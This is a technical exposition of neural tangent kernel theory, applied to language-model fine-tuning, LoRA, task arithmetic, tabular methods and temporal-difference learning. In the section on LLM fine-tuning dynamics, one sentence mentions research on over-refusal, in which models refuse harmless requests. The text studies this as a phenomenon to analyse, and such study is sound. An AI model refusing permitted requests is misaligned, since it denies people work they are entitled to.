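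A more direct test is to put the weight change from an ordinary fine-tuning run into the network linearised around the pretrained weights. If fine-tuning was lazy, the linearised network should do about as well as the fine-tuned one. With the Adam optimiser and 64 examples per class, the linearised network recovered 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning on SST-2, but only 26% on SNLI. With 16 examples per class, it did worse on SNLI than the pretrained model.

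Malladi and colleagues conclude that the kernel can solve 12 of the 14 tasks and that eight consistently show kernel behaviour. These counts depend on thresholds they chose by hand. The kernel had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy, the linearised network had to recover half of the improvement, and kernel entries had to change by less than 200% on average. In the earlier sections, a kernel in the lazy regime drifted by a few per cent or less, and far fewer tasks would meet that standard.

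### What the prompt changes

The kernel came much closer to matching fine-tuning when the input included a prompt. On CR, a set of product reviews, standard fine-tuning without a prompt reached 92.7% accuracy with 64 examples per class, and its kernel reached 82.6%. With a prompt, fine-tuning reached 94.3% and its kernel reached 93.7%. The new output layer's random weights can't explain the 10-point gap without a prompt, because Malladi and colleagues first trained that layer with the rest of the network frozen.

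They also tried an almost empty prompt, which adds only a blank after the review. With 16 examples per class on SST-2, fine-tuning still reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the full prompt, but the kernel's accuracy dropped from 88.3% to 78.3%. A poor prompt can therefore make the fixed kernel a bad description of fine-tuning while barely lowering the accuracy of fine-tuning itself.

The same idea might explain the failures. The TREC prompt is just a blank and a colon, which gives little indication that the task is to classify a question. The SNLI prompt joins two sentences with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and the result with "Maybe" is often ungrammatical. But these explanations came after the results, and other tasks fit them poorly. The pretrained model did much better than chance on SNLI and the similar task MNLI, yet the kernel failed on both. On RTE, which also tests whether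 one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model was near chance, yet the kernel came within 2.4 points of fine-tuning. So a good score before fine-tuning doesn't reliably indicate that fine-tuning will be lazy.

Adam needs a different kernel because it rescales each parameter's step. Early in training with a small learning rate, it roughly uses only the sign of each gradient component. The matching kernel is ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), which isn't symmetric, so training on one input can affect another more than the reverse. Malladi and colleagues cite work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

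### Adding and subtracting what fine-tuning changed

If fine-tuning were lazy, one could combine tasks by adding their weight changes, because adding two weight changes in a linearised network also adds the output changes they produce. Researchers had already found that adding weight changes works surprisingly well in practice, and some had suggested that lazy fine-tuning was the reason.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and satellite images. For each task, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "task vector". Adding all eight vectors to the pretrained weights should produce one network that can do every task. Subtracting one vector should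 remove the network's ability to do that task while keeping at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Average accuracy after adding, smallest and largest model | Accuracy on the forgotten task, smallest and largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4%, 64.4% | 48.4%, 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4%, 85.1% | 24.0%, 18.0% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearised network | 57.1%, 75.2% | 14.8%, 12.1% |
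| Fine-tuning the linearised network | 76.5%, 88.5% | 10.9%, 7.9% |

The linearised network lost 10 to 14 points of accuracy when it used the ordinary task vectors for addition, and it was also much less accurate on single tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP therefore wasn't lazy, and the nonlinear part of the change contributed to the combined network's accuracy.

Task arithmetic also requires the traffic sign vector to leave the outputs for satellite images unchanged, which linearity alone doesn't guarantee. In a linearised network, training on a traffic sign affects the output for a satellite image only through the kernel value between the two images, so the tasks don't interfere if all such values are zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use "weight disentanglement" for the general property that each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs, whether or not the network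 is linear in its weights. As they acknowledge, this property is equivalent to their definition of successful task arithmetic, so it doesn't explain how a network comes to have it.

They found that the eigenmodes of the CLIP kernel used for satellite images were concentrated on those images and much weaker on photographs of cars. When they repeated the addition experiment from random initial weights, the smallest model averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks but only 5.5% after addition, about the same as an untrained network. Fine-tuning the linearised network from random weights failed in the same way. Pretraining therefore produces the separation between tasks, and a kernel fixed at random initialisation would lack it.

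The last row of the table shows the results of fine-tuning the linearised network itself, which keeps the kernel constant by construction. This nearly closed the gap in single-task accuracy and gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning for both addition and forgetting. Fine-tuning a linearised network can therefore work well even when the linearisation describes ordinary training poorly.

### The effect of one training step

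Even if the kernel changes over a training run, it changes little in one small step. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses this to study how training a language model on one answer changes the probabilities of other answers.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities π. For a step with learning rate η on input x, the derivation of the change at another input x′ is:

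1. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores at x. For cross-entropy, G is π(x) with 1 subtracted at the correct token.
2. The scores at x′ change by about −ηK(x′, x)G, where K is the tangent kernel for the scores.
3. The log-probabilities at x′ change by about −ηA(x′)K(x′, x)G, where A subtracts the probability-weighted average from the score changes, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

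The approximation error shrinks as η². With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K(x′, x) has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests. The analysis covers only the first token of each answer, and still requires an approximation to fit in GPU memory.

Suppose there are three possible tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at both inputs, and K is the identity matrix. Supervised fine-tuning trains on correct answers, so let the third token be the correct one. Then G = (0.6, 0.3, −0.9), and with η = 0.1 the log-probabilities at x′ change by about −0.024, +0.006 and +0.126. The answer to one prompt thus becomes more likely in response to another, even if it is wrong there. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* hypothesises that this kind of influence explains why fine-tuning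 strengthens hallucinations in which a model reuses phrases or facts from its answers to other questions.

Preference training also pushes down the probability of some answers. Reversing the push on the third token changes the log-probabilities by +0.024, −0.006 and −0.126. The most likely token gains probability, while the second token loses some even though it was not pushed down directly. If the push continued at the same strength, the second token's probability would fall to zero. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect" and use it to explain why running direct preference optimisation (DPO) for too long on a fixed set of answers can make even the preferred answers less likely.

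The three-token example isn't enough to produce that decline, because DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If both answers are single tokens following the same prompt, and K is the identity, the combined step changes the preferred token's log-probability in proportion to 1 − π₊ + π₋, which is always positive. Here π₊ and π₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. The decline therefore requires other conditions, such as longer answers whose later tokens follow different text, or a kernel that spreads the downward push unevenly.

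The decomposition can be used to forecast one small step, but not a whole run, because A and G change with the probabilities even if K stays fixed. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, where the training answers also change.

### Low-rank updates

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and rank r = 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

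LoRA starts one of its thin matrices at zero and the other at random values, so their product starts at zero. This resembles the toy network ab with a = 10 and b = 0. At the start, only the zero matrix receives a gradient, which is a random projection of the gradient for the full matrix. Random projections approximately preserve inner products when the rank r is large enough, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent is lazy, LoRA with a large enough rank is too.

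Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, point out that the required rank grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε, and that this account treats the random matrix as almost untrained. They keep the network linear in the product BA but train both thin matrices. The loss is then bowl-shaped as a function of the product but not of B and A, so training could in principle get stuck in a local minimum.

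With N examples and K outputs per example, full fine-tuning provably has a best solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. For example, suppose three training examples, with one output each, require a 2 × 2 update [[w, x], [y, z]] to have w = 1, z = 4 and x = −y. A rank-one update needs wz = xy, which would mean 4 = −x². No real x satisfies this, so the solution needs rank two. The bound allows rank two, since 2 × 3/2 = 3 = KN.

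They also prove that LoRA has no bad local minima if r(r + 1)/2 > KN. The proof adds a tiny random term to the loss. For training to stop at a point with all r directions in use, the random term would have to satisfy r(r + 1)/2 conditions, and the data provide only KN free numbers to meet them. If there are more conditions than free numbers, the probability that such a point exists is zero. Every other stopping point leaves at least one direction unused. An earlier theorem shows that such a point is a global minimum unless the loss curves downwards there, in which case gradient descent almost never settles on it.

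For 32 examples with two outputs, the theorem requires a rank of at least 11. The required rank rises to 200 for 10,000 examples with two outputs, and to 1,789 for 32 examples whose outputs are scores for 50,000 tokens. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lower ranks may also work. Still, the theorem covers few-example classification much better than training a model to write text.

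Jang and colleagues tested the theorem on text, image and speech models with 32 to 64 training examples. Training reached the same loss at every rank but took longer at lower ranks. A very low rank might therefore save memory per step but lose some of that benefit by requiring more steps.

Jang and colleagues trained linearised models, so these tests can't show whether practical LoRA runs stay lazy. To justify assuming that they do, Jang and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues, whose results for full fine-tuning support the assumption on some tasks and contradict it on others. Malladi and colleagues also found that LoRA and its kernel reached accuracies similar to those of full fine-tuning and its kernel on several tasks. However, they used rank 8, which is small for an argument based on random projections, and similar accuracies are weaker evidence than measuring directly how the kernel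 changed during LoRA training.

### When the derivation is usable

The kernel approximation is safest over a whole fine-tuning run when a good prompt makes the task similar to pretraining, there are a few dozen examples per class, and the learning rate is small. The learning rate matters even when the kernel can solve the task. On AG News, a news dataset, the kernel came within a few points of the accuracy of Adam fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but that their search for the most accurate run selected a larger one.

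The effects of more data and longer training are harder to separate, because the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples. Going from 16 to 64 examples per class raised the limit on a two-class task from about 1,000 steps to about 4,000, and the average kernel change on SST-2 rose from 39% to 66%. As the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 64 to 512, the kernel's shortfall in accuracy grew from 6 to 8 to 11 points on MNLI but shrank from 24 to 15 to 9 on TREC.

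Task arithmetic also works best close to the pretrained weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that tasks interfered little with each other when the task vectors were scaled down, but much more when they were scaled above their original length. They cite earlier evidence that small learning rates and few training steps help task arithmetic.

Model size may also help, but the evidence is limited. Linearising CLIP's summed task vectors reduced accuracy by 14 points in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. Both are much smaller than the strongest current models, and the language-model measurements come from one model with 125 million parameters, so extrapolating to the strongest models would be a guess.

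One can check whether a run was lazy by putting its weight change into the linearised network, but only after the run has finished. The pretrained kernel's accuracy can be computed beforehand. Low accuracy is a good warning that fine-tuning won't be lazy, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be, as AG News shows.

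## Tabular data

In the image comparisons, fixed kernels did best with small datasets and fully connected networks. Tabular problems often involve both. Many tables have only a few hundred or a few thousand rows, and the order of the columns is usually arbitrary, so there is little reason to use convolutions. Tabular data are therefore where a fixed kernel is most likely to describe practical networks.

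### Small classification tasks

In the small-data study mentioned earlier, Arora and colleagues also used 90 classification tasks from the public UCI dataset repository, each with at most 5,000 examples. They computed the infinite-width tangent kernel of fully connected networks and used it in a support vector machine. They compared this method with finite networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees), and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which doesn't come from a neural network.

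In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on the same 90 tasks but tuned the two kernels more carefully.

| Classifier | Average accuracy, Arora and colleagues | Average accuracy, Shankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | 81.95% | 83.2% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | – |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% | 83.4% |
| Network with the 1/√m scaling | 81.02% | – |

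In the original study, the tangent kernel narrowly came first, beating the random forest on 42 datasets and losing to it on 40. It did better as a description of networks, since its accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the network's on every dataset. Other classifiers, such as random forests, sometimes differed from both by as much as 20 points.

The set-up weakens the connection to training, though. A support vector machine doesn't solve the gradient-flow equation for the squared loss. The researchers also tuned how many lower layers to treat as frozen, so on some datasets the best kernel may describe a network in which only the upper layers train.

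The original study chose each kernel's settings on a single split of the data, which is unreliable when a dataset has only a few hundred rows. When Shankar and colleagues averaged over four splits, the tangent kernel's lead disappeared, so that lead depended on how the kernels were tuned. The remaining 0.2-point difference doesn't show that the Gaussian kernel is better. Both of their accuracy figures are probably a little too high, because they used the same four splits to choose the settings and to report accuracy.

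The neural derivation therefore deserves little credit for the kernel's accuracy on these tasks. The formula of Karkada and colleagues for a kernel's modes suggests why. Both kernels give the same values if we rotate all the inputs together, and for any such kernel the formula gives the same modes, with eigenvalues that differ only by a constant for each polynomial degree. Two kernels that learn the same patterns in a similar order should often reach similar accuracy. (The formula was least accurate on spreadsheet data, so this is only a plausible explanation.)

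Networks don't always match the kernel as closely as they did in the original study. *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) reports that, on ten UCI datasets, tangent kernels did much better than the five-layer networks of width 1,024 used to approximate infinitely wide ones. As in the image comparisons, unfinished training could explain part of the gap.

### Recursive feature machines

A fixed kernel can't learn which columns matter. If only two of a table's 50 columns affect the target, the kernel gives a low similarity to two rows that agree on those two columns but differ on the other 48. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes the recursive feature machine, which learns how to weight the columns with kernel regression alone.

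1. Start with a matrix M equal to the identity, which weights all columns equally.
2. Fit kernel regression with the kernel exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))). When M is the identity, this is the Laplace kernel.
3. At every training row, compute the gradient ∇f(x) of the fitted predictor with respect to the input. Replace M with the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the rows.
4. Return to step 2 with the new M, and repeat a few times.

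The gradient in step 3 measures how the prediction changes when an entry in the table changes. The tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the network's parameters instead.

For example, suppose a table has two columns and four rows, and the fitted predictor has gradients (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1), (−3, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1) at those rows. The average outer product, M, has 9 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With γ = 1, two rows that differ by 1 in either column alone had a kernel value of 0.37 before the update. Afterwards the value is 0.05 if they differ in the influential column and 0.90 if they differ in the other. The next fit therefore shares more information between rows that differ only in the less influential column. If the predictor depended on the sum of the columns, M would have nonzero off-diagonal entries and would give weight to differences in that sum.

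Reweighting can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The earlier estimate of 167,000 examples for learning a cubic pattern in 100 dimensions applies to kernels that treat every direction alike. If reweighting removes 99 of those directions, the kernel needs far fewer examples, but the first fit must be good enough to show which direction to keep.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of 121 classification datasets, the largest with about 130,000 examples.

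| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel, no reweighting | 83.76% |
| Tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.81% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The right baseline for the recursive feature machine is the Laplace kernel, which is the same method without the learned weights. Reweighting added 1.6 points, removing about a tenth of the errors. The recursive feature machine's lead over the tangent kernel is 2.7 points, but this overstates the benefit of feature learning because it includes the gain from switching to a Laplace kernel. Reweighting tended to help more on larger datasets, which fits the earlier finding that fixed kernels are most competitive when data are scarce.

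### Do networks learn features this way?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose a claim about neural networks called the deep neural feature ansatz. For a layer with weight matrix W, the matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. They claim that, throughout training, WᵀW is proportional to the average outer product of the network's gradients with respect to that layer's input. Under this claim, each layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output.

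To test this, they trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on the 121 datasets. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They also proved the claim in several special cases.

The correlation between WᵀW and the average gradient outer product is weaker evidence than it seems, because both matrices depend on the first-layer weights W. For a network f(x) = g(Wx), the chain rule gives ∇f(x) = Wᵀ∇g, so the average outer product is WᵀSW, where S is the average of ∇g∇gᵀ. If the later layers are about equally sensitive to every direction in the first layer's output, S is close to a multiple of the identity, and the two matrices are nearly proportional whatever W is.

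The main theorem relies on this effect. It assumes Gaussian inputs and random, infinitely wide later layers. Because it allows W to be any matrix, including an untrained one, it can't show that training produces the proportionality. The other proofs follow gradient descent, but they start the trained layer at zero and cover only a single example, a single step or a linear network with one hidden layer.

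The balanced linear network solved earlier is a counterexample to exact proportionality when both layers train to the end. With modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, WᵀW has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, but the average outer product has eigenvalues 16, 4 and 1. The average outer product has the right directions in the right order, but it gives too much weight to the strongest one. Taking its square root fixes this. Even without the square root, the entries of the two matrices have a correlation of 0.96, so a high correlation can't establish that they are proportional.

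The benchmark results also don't show whether networks and recursive feature machines learn features by the same mechanism. If they do, something else must explain why the networks were 6 points less accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that networks are less efficient because they start choosing features while their predictions are still poor. That is possible, but it would mean that the two procedures differ in an important way.

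The recursive feature machine can work even if the claim about networks is false. Statisticians had already used gradients of a fitted function to find the directions that matter, and one earlier method alternated between fitting the function and estimating its gradients. The algorithm is best judged as a kernel method that learns its own measure of similarity.

### xRFM and current benchmarks

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to larger tables and to the fact that a column in a table usually means something by itself. The original Laplace kernel doesn't take this into account. It measures ordinary distance, so its values don't change if we replace two columns, such as age and blood pressure, with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Decision trees use the meaning of individual columns by splitting on one column at a time, which may explain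 much of their success on tabular data.

xRFM can therefore use kernels that measure distance column by column, and it can keep only the diagonal of the average outer product. It also tempers the reweighting by raising that matrix to a power, usually ¼ or ½, and multiplying the inputs by the result. A power of ½ gives the original rule. A power of ¼ gives the square-root rule that matches the linear network above.

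To handle large tables, xRFM first fits a recursive feature machine to a sample of the rows and finds the direction in which its predictions vary most. It splits the table at the median along that direction and repeats the process until each part has at most about 60,000 rows. It then fits a separate model to each part. The separate models can also rely on different columns. In a synthetic example, the target depended on one set of three columns when another column was positive and on a different set when it was negative. xRFM split the data on that column and found the right set on each side.

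Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with its main competitors, gradient-boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Gradient-boosted trees add small decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, and tabular foundation models are networks pretrained for use on new tables.

| Benchmark | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| TALENT, 300 datasets | Best of 32 methods | Third, ahead of boosted trees |
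| TabArena-Lite, 51 datasets | In the top three | Competitive |
| 17 large datasets from the meta-test benchmark | Best | Second |

The methods compared with xRFM on TALENT included TabPFN-v2, a pretrained transformer. On TabArena-Lite, xRFM had a lower average normalised error on regression than every method except TabDPT, another pretrained model. TabArena-Lite has only 13 regression datasets, so its ranking is less certain than TALENT's. These 2025 results, reported by xRFM's developers, show that a kernel method with learned features could compete with the best tabular methods of that year. TabArena is designed to be updated as new methods appear, so xRFM's position may have changed since then.

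On the TALENT regression datasets, xRFM also did significantly better than ordinary kernel regression and the original recursive feature machine. The improvement over the original shows that xRFM's success depends on both the reweighting rule and design choices specific to tables.

### A tangent kernel for trees

The derivation of the tangent kernel requires only that a model's output be differentiable in its parameters, so it also applies to models other than neural networks. An ordinary decision tree's output is not differentiable in its split parameters, because each split sends a row either left or right. A soft tree sends a row x left with probability σ(w · x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and outputs the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Gradient descent can then train the splits and the leaf values together.

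Kanoh and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of Infinite Tree Ensembles*, add up the outputs of m soft trees and divide by √m, so the number of trees plays the part of width. As m goes to infinity, the kernel for trees of depth d becomes

K(x, x′) = 2ᵈ d (x · x′) Tᵈ⁻¹ T′ + (2T)ᵈ.

Here T is the average of σ(u · x)σ(u · x′) over random Gaussian weights u, and T′ is the same average with the derivative of σ in place of σ. The term containing T′ comes from training the splits, and (2T)ᵈ comes from training the leaves. With a few hundred trees, the kernel is already close to its limit before training starts, and training changes it by at most order 1/√m. At depth one, the formula matches the kernel of a network with one hidden layer and nonlinearity σ, up to a constant.

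The formula also explains why very deep soft trees do badly. With inputs of length one and a fairly steep σ (a scale factor of 2 in the paper's notation), the leaf term for two perpendicular inputs at depth 1 is 59% of its value for identical inputs. This falls to 20% at depth 3 and about 0.003% at depth 20. Deep trees therefore treat almost every pair of different rows as unrelated, so fitting one row does little to improve predictions for the others. In tests on the 90 UCI datasets, accuracy rose with depth at first and then fell, as the formula suggests.

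At its best setting, the tree kernel beat the network kernel on 35% of these datasets, although its average accuracy was often lower. The Gaussian kernel beat the network kernel on only 12%, which seems to contradict Shankar and colleagues. But Kanoh and Sugiyama tuned on a single split and used almost no ridge, so tuning may again explain the difference.

The theory does not cover the tree models that people use most. As σ becomes steeper, soft splits approach the hard splits of ordinary decision trees, and the proof that the kernel stays nearly fixed no longer holds. The derivation also assumes that all trees are trained at once, but boosting adds them one after another.

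### Networks and boosting, one step at a time

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, compare networks with boosting in a way that doesn't require a fixed kernel. Instead of linearising the network once, at its initial weights, they linearise it again at every training step and add up the changes:

f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₜ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

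The toy network abx shows how much this helps. When it starts from a = b = 0.1 and is trained on x = 1 with target 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, its output ends at 1. Linearising the network at its initial weights and then inserting the final weights gives 0.19, while the step-by-step sum gives 0.975. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sum is about 0.998.

Jeffares and colleagues found the same pattern in a network of width 200 trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. Step-by-step linearisation reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude when the learning rate was small. AdamW needed smaller learning rates than plain stochastic gradient descent because it takes larger steps.

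With plain gradient descent, each term in the sum can be written as minus the learning rate times a sum of kernel values multiplied by errors. This is a discrete version of the path kernel formula. Both need gradients recorded throughout the run, including at the test inputs, so neither is a forecast.

Gradient boosting, like a neural network, updates its prediction at x by a weighted sum of training errors. With the squared loss, each new tree predicts the average remaining error in the leaf that x falls into, and the model adds a fraction of that prediction. The average gives weight 1/r to each of the r training rows in the same leaf as x and zero to all others. Boosting and a network therefore differ in the kernel that sets these weights at each step.

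Jeffares and colleagues use this parallel to study why boosted trees often do better than networks on irregular tables. In *Random at First, Fast at Last*, Sergazinov, Wu and Yin (2025) summarise the diagnosis as two weaknesses of network kernels: the kernels' values can grow without limit, and the kernels start out unrelated to the data and adapt slowly.

The weights a tree gives the training rows add up to one for every input, however extreme. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a test row by 100 multiplies its kernel values with the training rows by 100, so every correction during training changes the prediction for that row 100 times as much. This helps if the true relationship continues in a straight line, but does harm if the row contains a typing error or comes from an unusual customer. Boosting also chooses new splits at each step to fit the current errors, while a network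 changes its kernel gradually as its weights change.

The step-by-step approximation also turns each prediction into a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term from the initial network. Jeffares and colleagues use the size of these weights to measure how complex the trained model is on different inputs. They found that complexity on test inputs diverged from complexity on training inputs in networks that grok, and in networks whose test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger. Like Litman and Guo's operators, these weights apply only to the labels used in the training run that produced them.

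### Choosing a preprocessing step

Based on this diagnosis, Sergazinov and colleagues replace each row x, before it enters the network, with the sines and cosines of D random weighted sums of its columns, multiplied by √(2/D). They draw the weights once and never train them. Since sin² + cos² = 1, the new input always has length √2, even if the original row contains an extreme value. They prove that this keeps the tangent kernel bounded.

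The change improved the average result in all 32 comparisons, which covered four kinds of network on eight datasets, with three runs each. Accuracy on the six classification datasets rose by 0.15 to 2.17 points, and the gains on the two regression datasets were also consistent.

These results make the preprocessing worth trying, but they don't confirm the explanation. The sines and cosines also give the network nonlinear features, which could help even on tables without extreme values. Clipping extreme values would bound the inputs without adding such features, so it would be a useful comparison. The experiments also lack boosted trees as a baseline, so they can't show whether the preprocessing closes the gap that motivated it.

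A bounded kernel can still be badly conditioned, so the theory doesn't fully support Sergazinov and colleagues' claim that the preprocessing keeps the kernel well conditioned and therefore speeds up training. For the two nearly identical inputs from earlier, the kernel values are at most 1, but the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix differ by a factor of 99. The method also needs tuning, since someone has to choose the number of random sums and the spread of their weights.

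### Where the derivation is useful

For prediction on a small table, there is little reason to compute a tangent kernel before trying a well-tuned Gaussian or Laplace kernel. The derivation is more useful for diagnosis. Before training, it can show that a kernel does not distinguish single columns from mixtures of them, or that an extreme row will have a disproportionate effect. After training, the step-by-step version can trace how the prediction for such a row arose. The derivation can also suggest design changes, as it did with the Fourier features, but only comparisons with simpler fixes and boosted trees can show whether those changes are worthwhile.

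## Learning value functions by reinforcement learning

For images, text and tables, the targets were fixed before training began. A program that learns from rewards usually has to compute its targets partly from its own predictions. The prediction equation still holds, but this feedback can make errors grow even when the tangent kernel stays constant.

The program, or agent, is in a state s, such as a position on a board, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward r and moves to the next state s′. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The value V(s) is the average total of future rewards from s under that policy, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35.

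An agent could learn values by recording the total reward that followed each state and fitting those totals. This is Monte Carlo learning, and it is ordinary supervised learning. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the total. It uses r + γV(s′) as the target for V(s), so the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and each step moves the parameters by ηδ∇V(s), where η is the learning rate. The rule takes the gradient of V(s) but treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same parameters. As Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, point out, the steps therefore don't follow the gradient of any loss.

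### The prediction equation with a moving target

Suppose there are finitely many states. Let V list the network's values for them, R the average rewards, and P the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Let D be a diagonal table of how often the agent updates each state. Replacing the fixed targets in the prediction equation with R + γPV gives

dV/dt = KD(R + γPV − V).

The true values V* satisfy V* = R + γPV*, so the error u = V − V* obeys

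du/dt = −KD(I − γP)u.

With a fixed kernel this is still a linear equation, and its solution is u(t) = exp(−KD(I − γP)t) u(0). In the supervised case, the solution lacks the factor I − γP, and every eigenmode shrinks as long as the kernel's eigenvalues are positive. The matrix KD(I − γP) need not be symmetric, and its eigenvalues can be complex, which makes errors oscillate, or have negative real parts, which makes errors diverge.

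A lookup table is a special case with one parameter per state, so the gradient of V(s) is 1 for that state's own parameter and 0 for the rest. This makes the kernel the identity matrix, so updating one state's value changes no other. In each row of D(I − γP), the diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the other entries, and every eigenvalue therefore has a positive real part. This kind of lookup-table learning converges in any environment as long as the agent keeps updating every state.

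### Two states are enough for divergence

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with reward 0, and the agent updates only state 1. The temporal-difference error is γv₂ − v₁, and the kernel spreads its effect to both values:

dv₁/dt = K₁₁(γv₂ − v₁) and dv₂/dt = K₂₁(γv₂ − v₁).

Subtracting γ times the second equation from the first shows that the gap v₁ − γv₂ decays at the rate K₁₁ − γK₂₁, so it shrinks only if K₁₁ is larger than γK₂₁. With K₁₁ = 1, K₂₁ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the gap grows as exp(0.8t), because each update raises the target by more than it raises the prediction. With a lookup table, K₂₁ = 0 and the gap decays as exp(−t).

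The simplest model with this kernel has a single weight w, with v₁ = w and v₂ = 2w. Starting from w = 1, v₁ grows from 1 to about 55 by time 5, and v₂ grows from 2 to about 109. If no state gives any reward, the true values are zero, and the model could represent them exactly with w = 0, so the failure comes from the learning rule rather than a lack of capacity.

The lookup table doesn't diverge here, but its values may not be correct. It never updates v₂, so v₁ settles at 0.9 times the initial value of v₂.

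Changing how often the agent updates each state can also restore convergence. Suppose state 2 ends the episode with reward 0. An update there has error −2w and gradient 2, so it contributes −4w to dw/dt, while an update at state 1 contributes 0.8w. Convergence needs more than one update of state 2 for every five of state 1. An agent that learns from its own visits easily meets this condition, since every visit to state 1 leads to a visit to state 2.

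### When lazy networks converge

Learning is on-policy when the data come from the policy whose values the agent is learning. In the long run, the frequencies in D then match how often the policy visits each state, and a short argument proves that learning converges for any fixed kernel with positive eigenvalues.

1. Measure the error by E = uᵀK⁻¹u. Differentiating gives dE/dt = −2uᵀD(I − γP)u, so the kernel cancels.
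2. Each entry of Pu is an average of u over next states, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.
3. Under the policy's own long-run frequencies, next states have the same distribution as current states. The D-weighted sum of squares of Pu is therefore at most that of u.
4. It follows that dE/dt ≤ −2(1 − γ) Σₛ dₛuₛ², where dₛ is the frequency of state s, so the error shrinks until it reaches zero.

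Step 3 fails in the two-state example, where the agent samples only state 1 but every next state is state 2.

Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, extend this argument to networks whose kernel moves slightly. They use the output scale α of Chizat and colleagues, and measure the error with the inverse of the initial kernel. If the model has enough parameters to fit every state independently, starts with small outputs, and has a large enough α, its values converge exponentially to the true ones. They assume on-policy data, a process that keeps visiting all its states, and steps so small that the randomness averages out. (They also explain how standard results extend the conclusion to random samples with a suitable schedule of shrinking steps.)

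When the model has fewer parameters than there are states, lazy training converges to a local solution. For the temporal-difference rule above, this solution's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the linearised model could achieve, plus a term of order 1/α. The factor is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so convergence doesn't guarantee accurate values.

Their spiral example, adapted from earlier work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, shows that nonlinearity alone can make on-policy training diverge. The model has one parameter and three states, and its possible value functions form a spiral in three-dimensional space. The temporal-difference updates rotate in the same direction as the spiral and push the model outwards along it. With α = 1, the values diverge. With α = 100, training is lazy. A tiny change in the parameter covers a large distance, so the model stays on a nearly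 straight part of the curve and training converges. But it converges to a point near the start and does not reach the true value function, which lies at the centre of the spiral.

Agazzi and Lu also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on random value functions. As predicted, a network with 100 neurons converged to the true values on a problem with 30 states, and one with 10 neurons converged to local solutions on a problem with 50 states. They chose output scales of 500 and 100 for these runs, so the tests confirm the theorem in the regime it covers.

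Cai and colleagues give explicit rates for wide ReLU networks with the 1/√m scaling. They train only the hidden weights, pull the weights back after any step that takes them further than a distance B from their starting point, and average the weights over the run. After T steps, the expected squared distance from the linearised solution is at most

16B²/((1 − γ)²T) + terms of order B³m^(−1/2) and B^(5/2)m^(−1/4).

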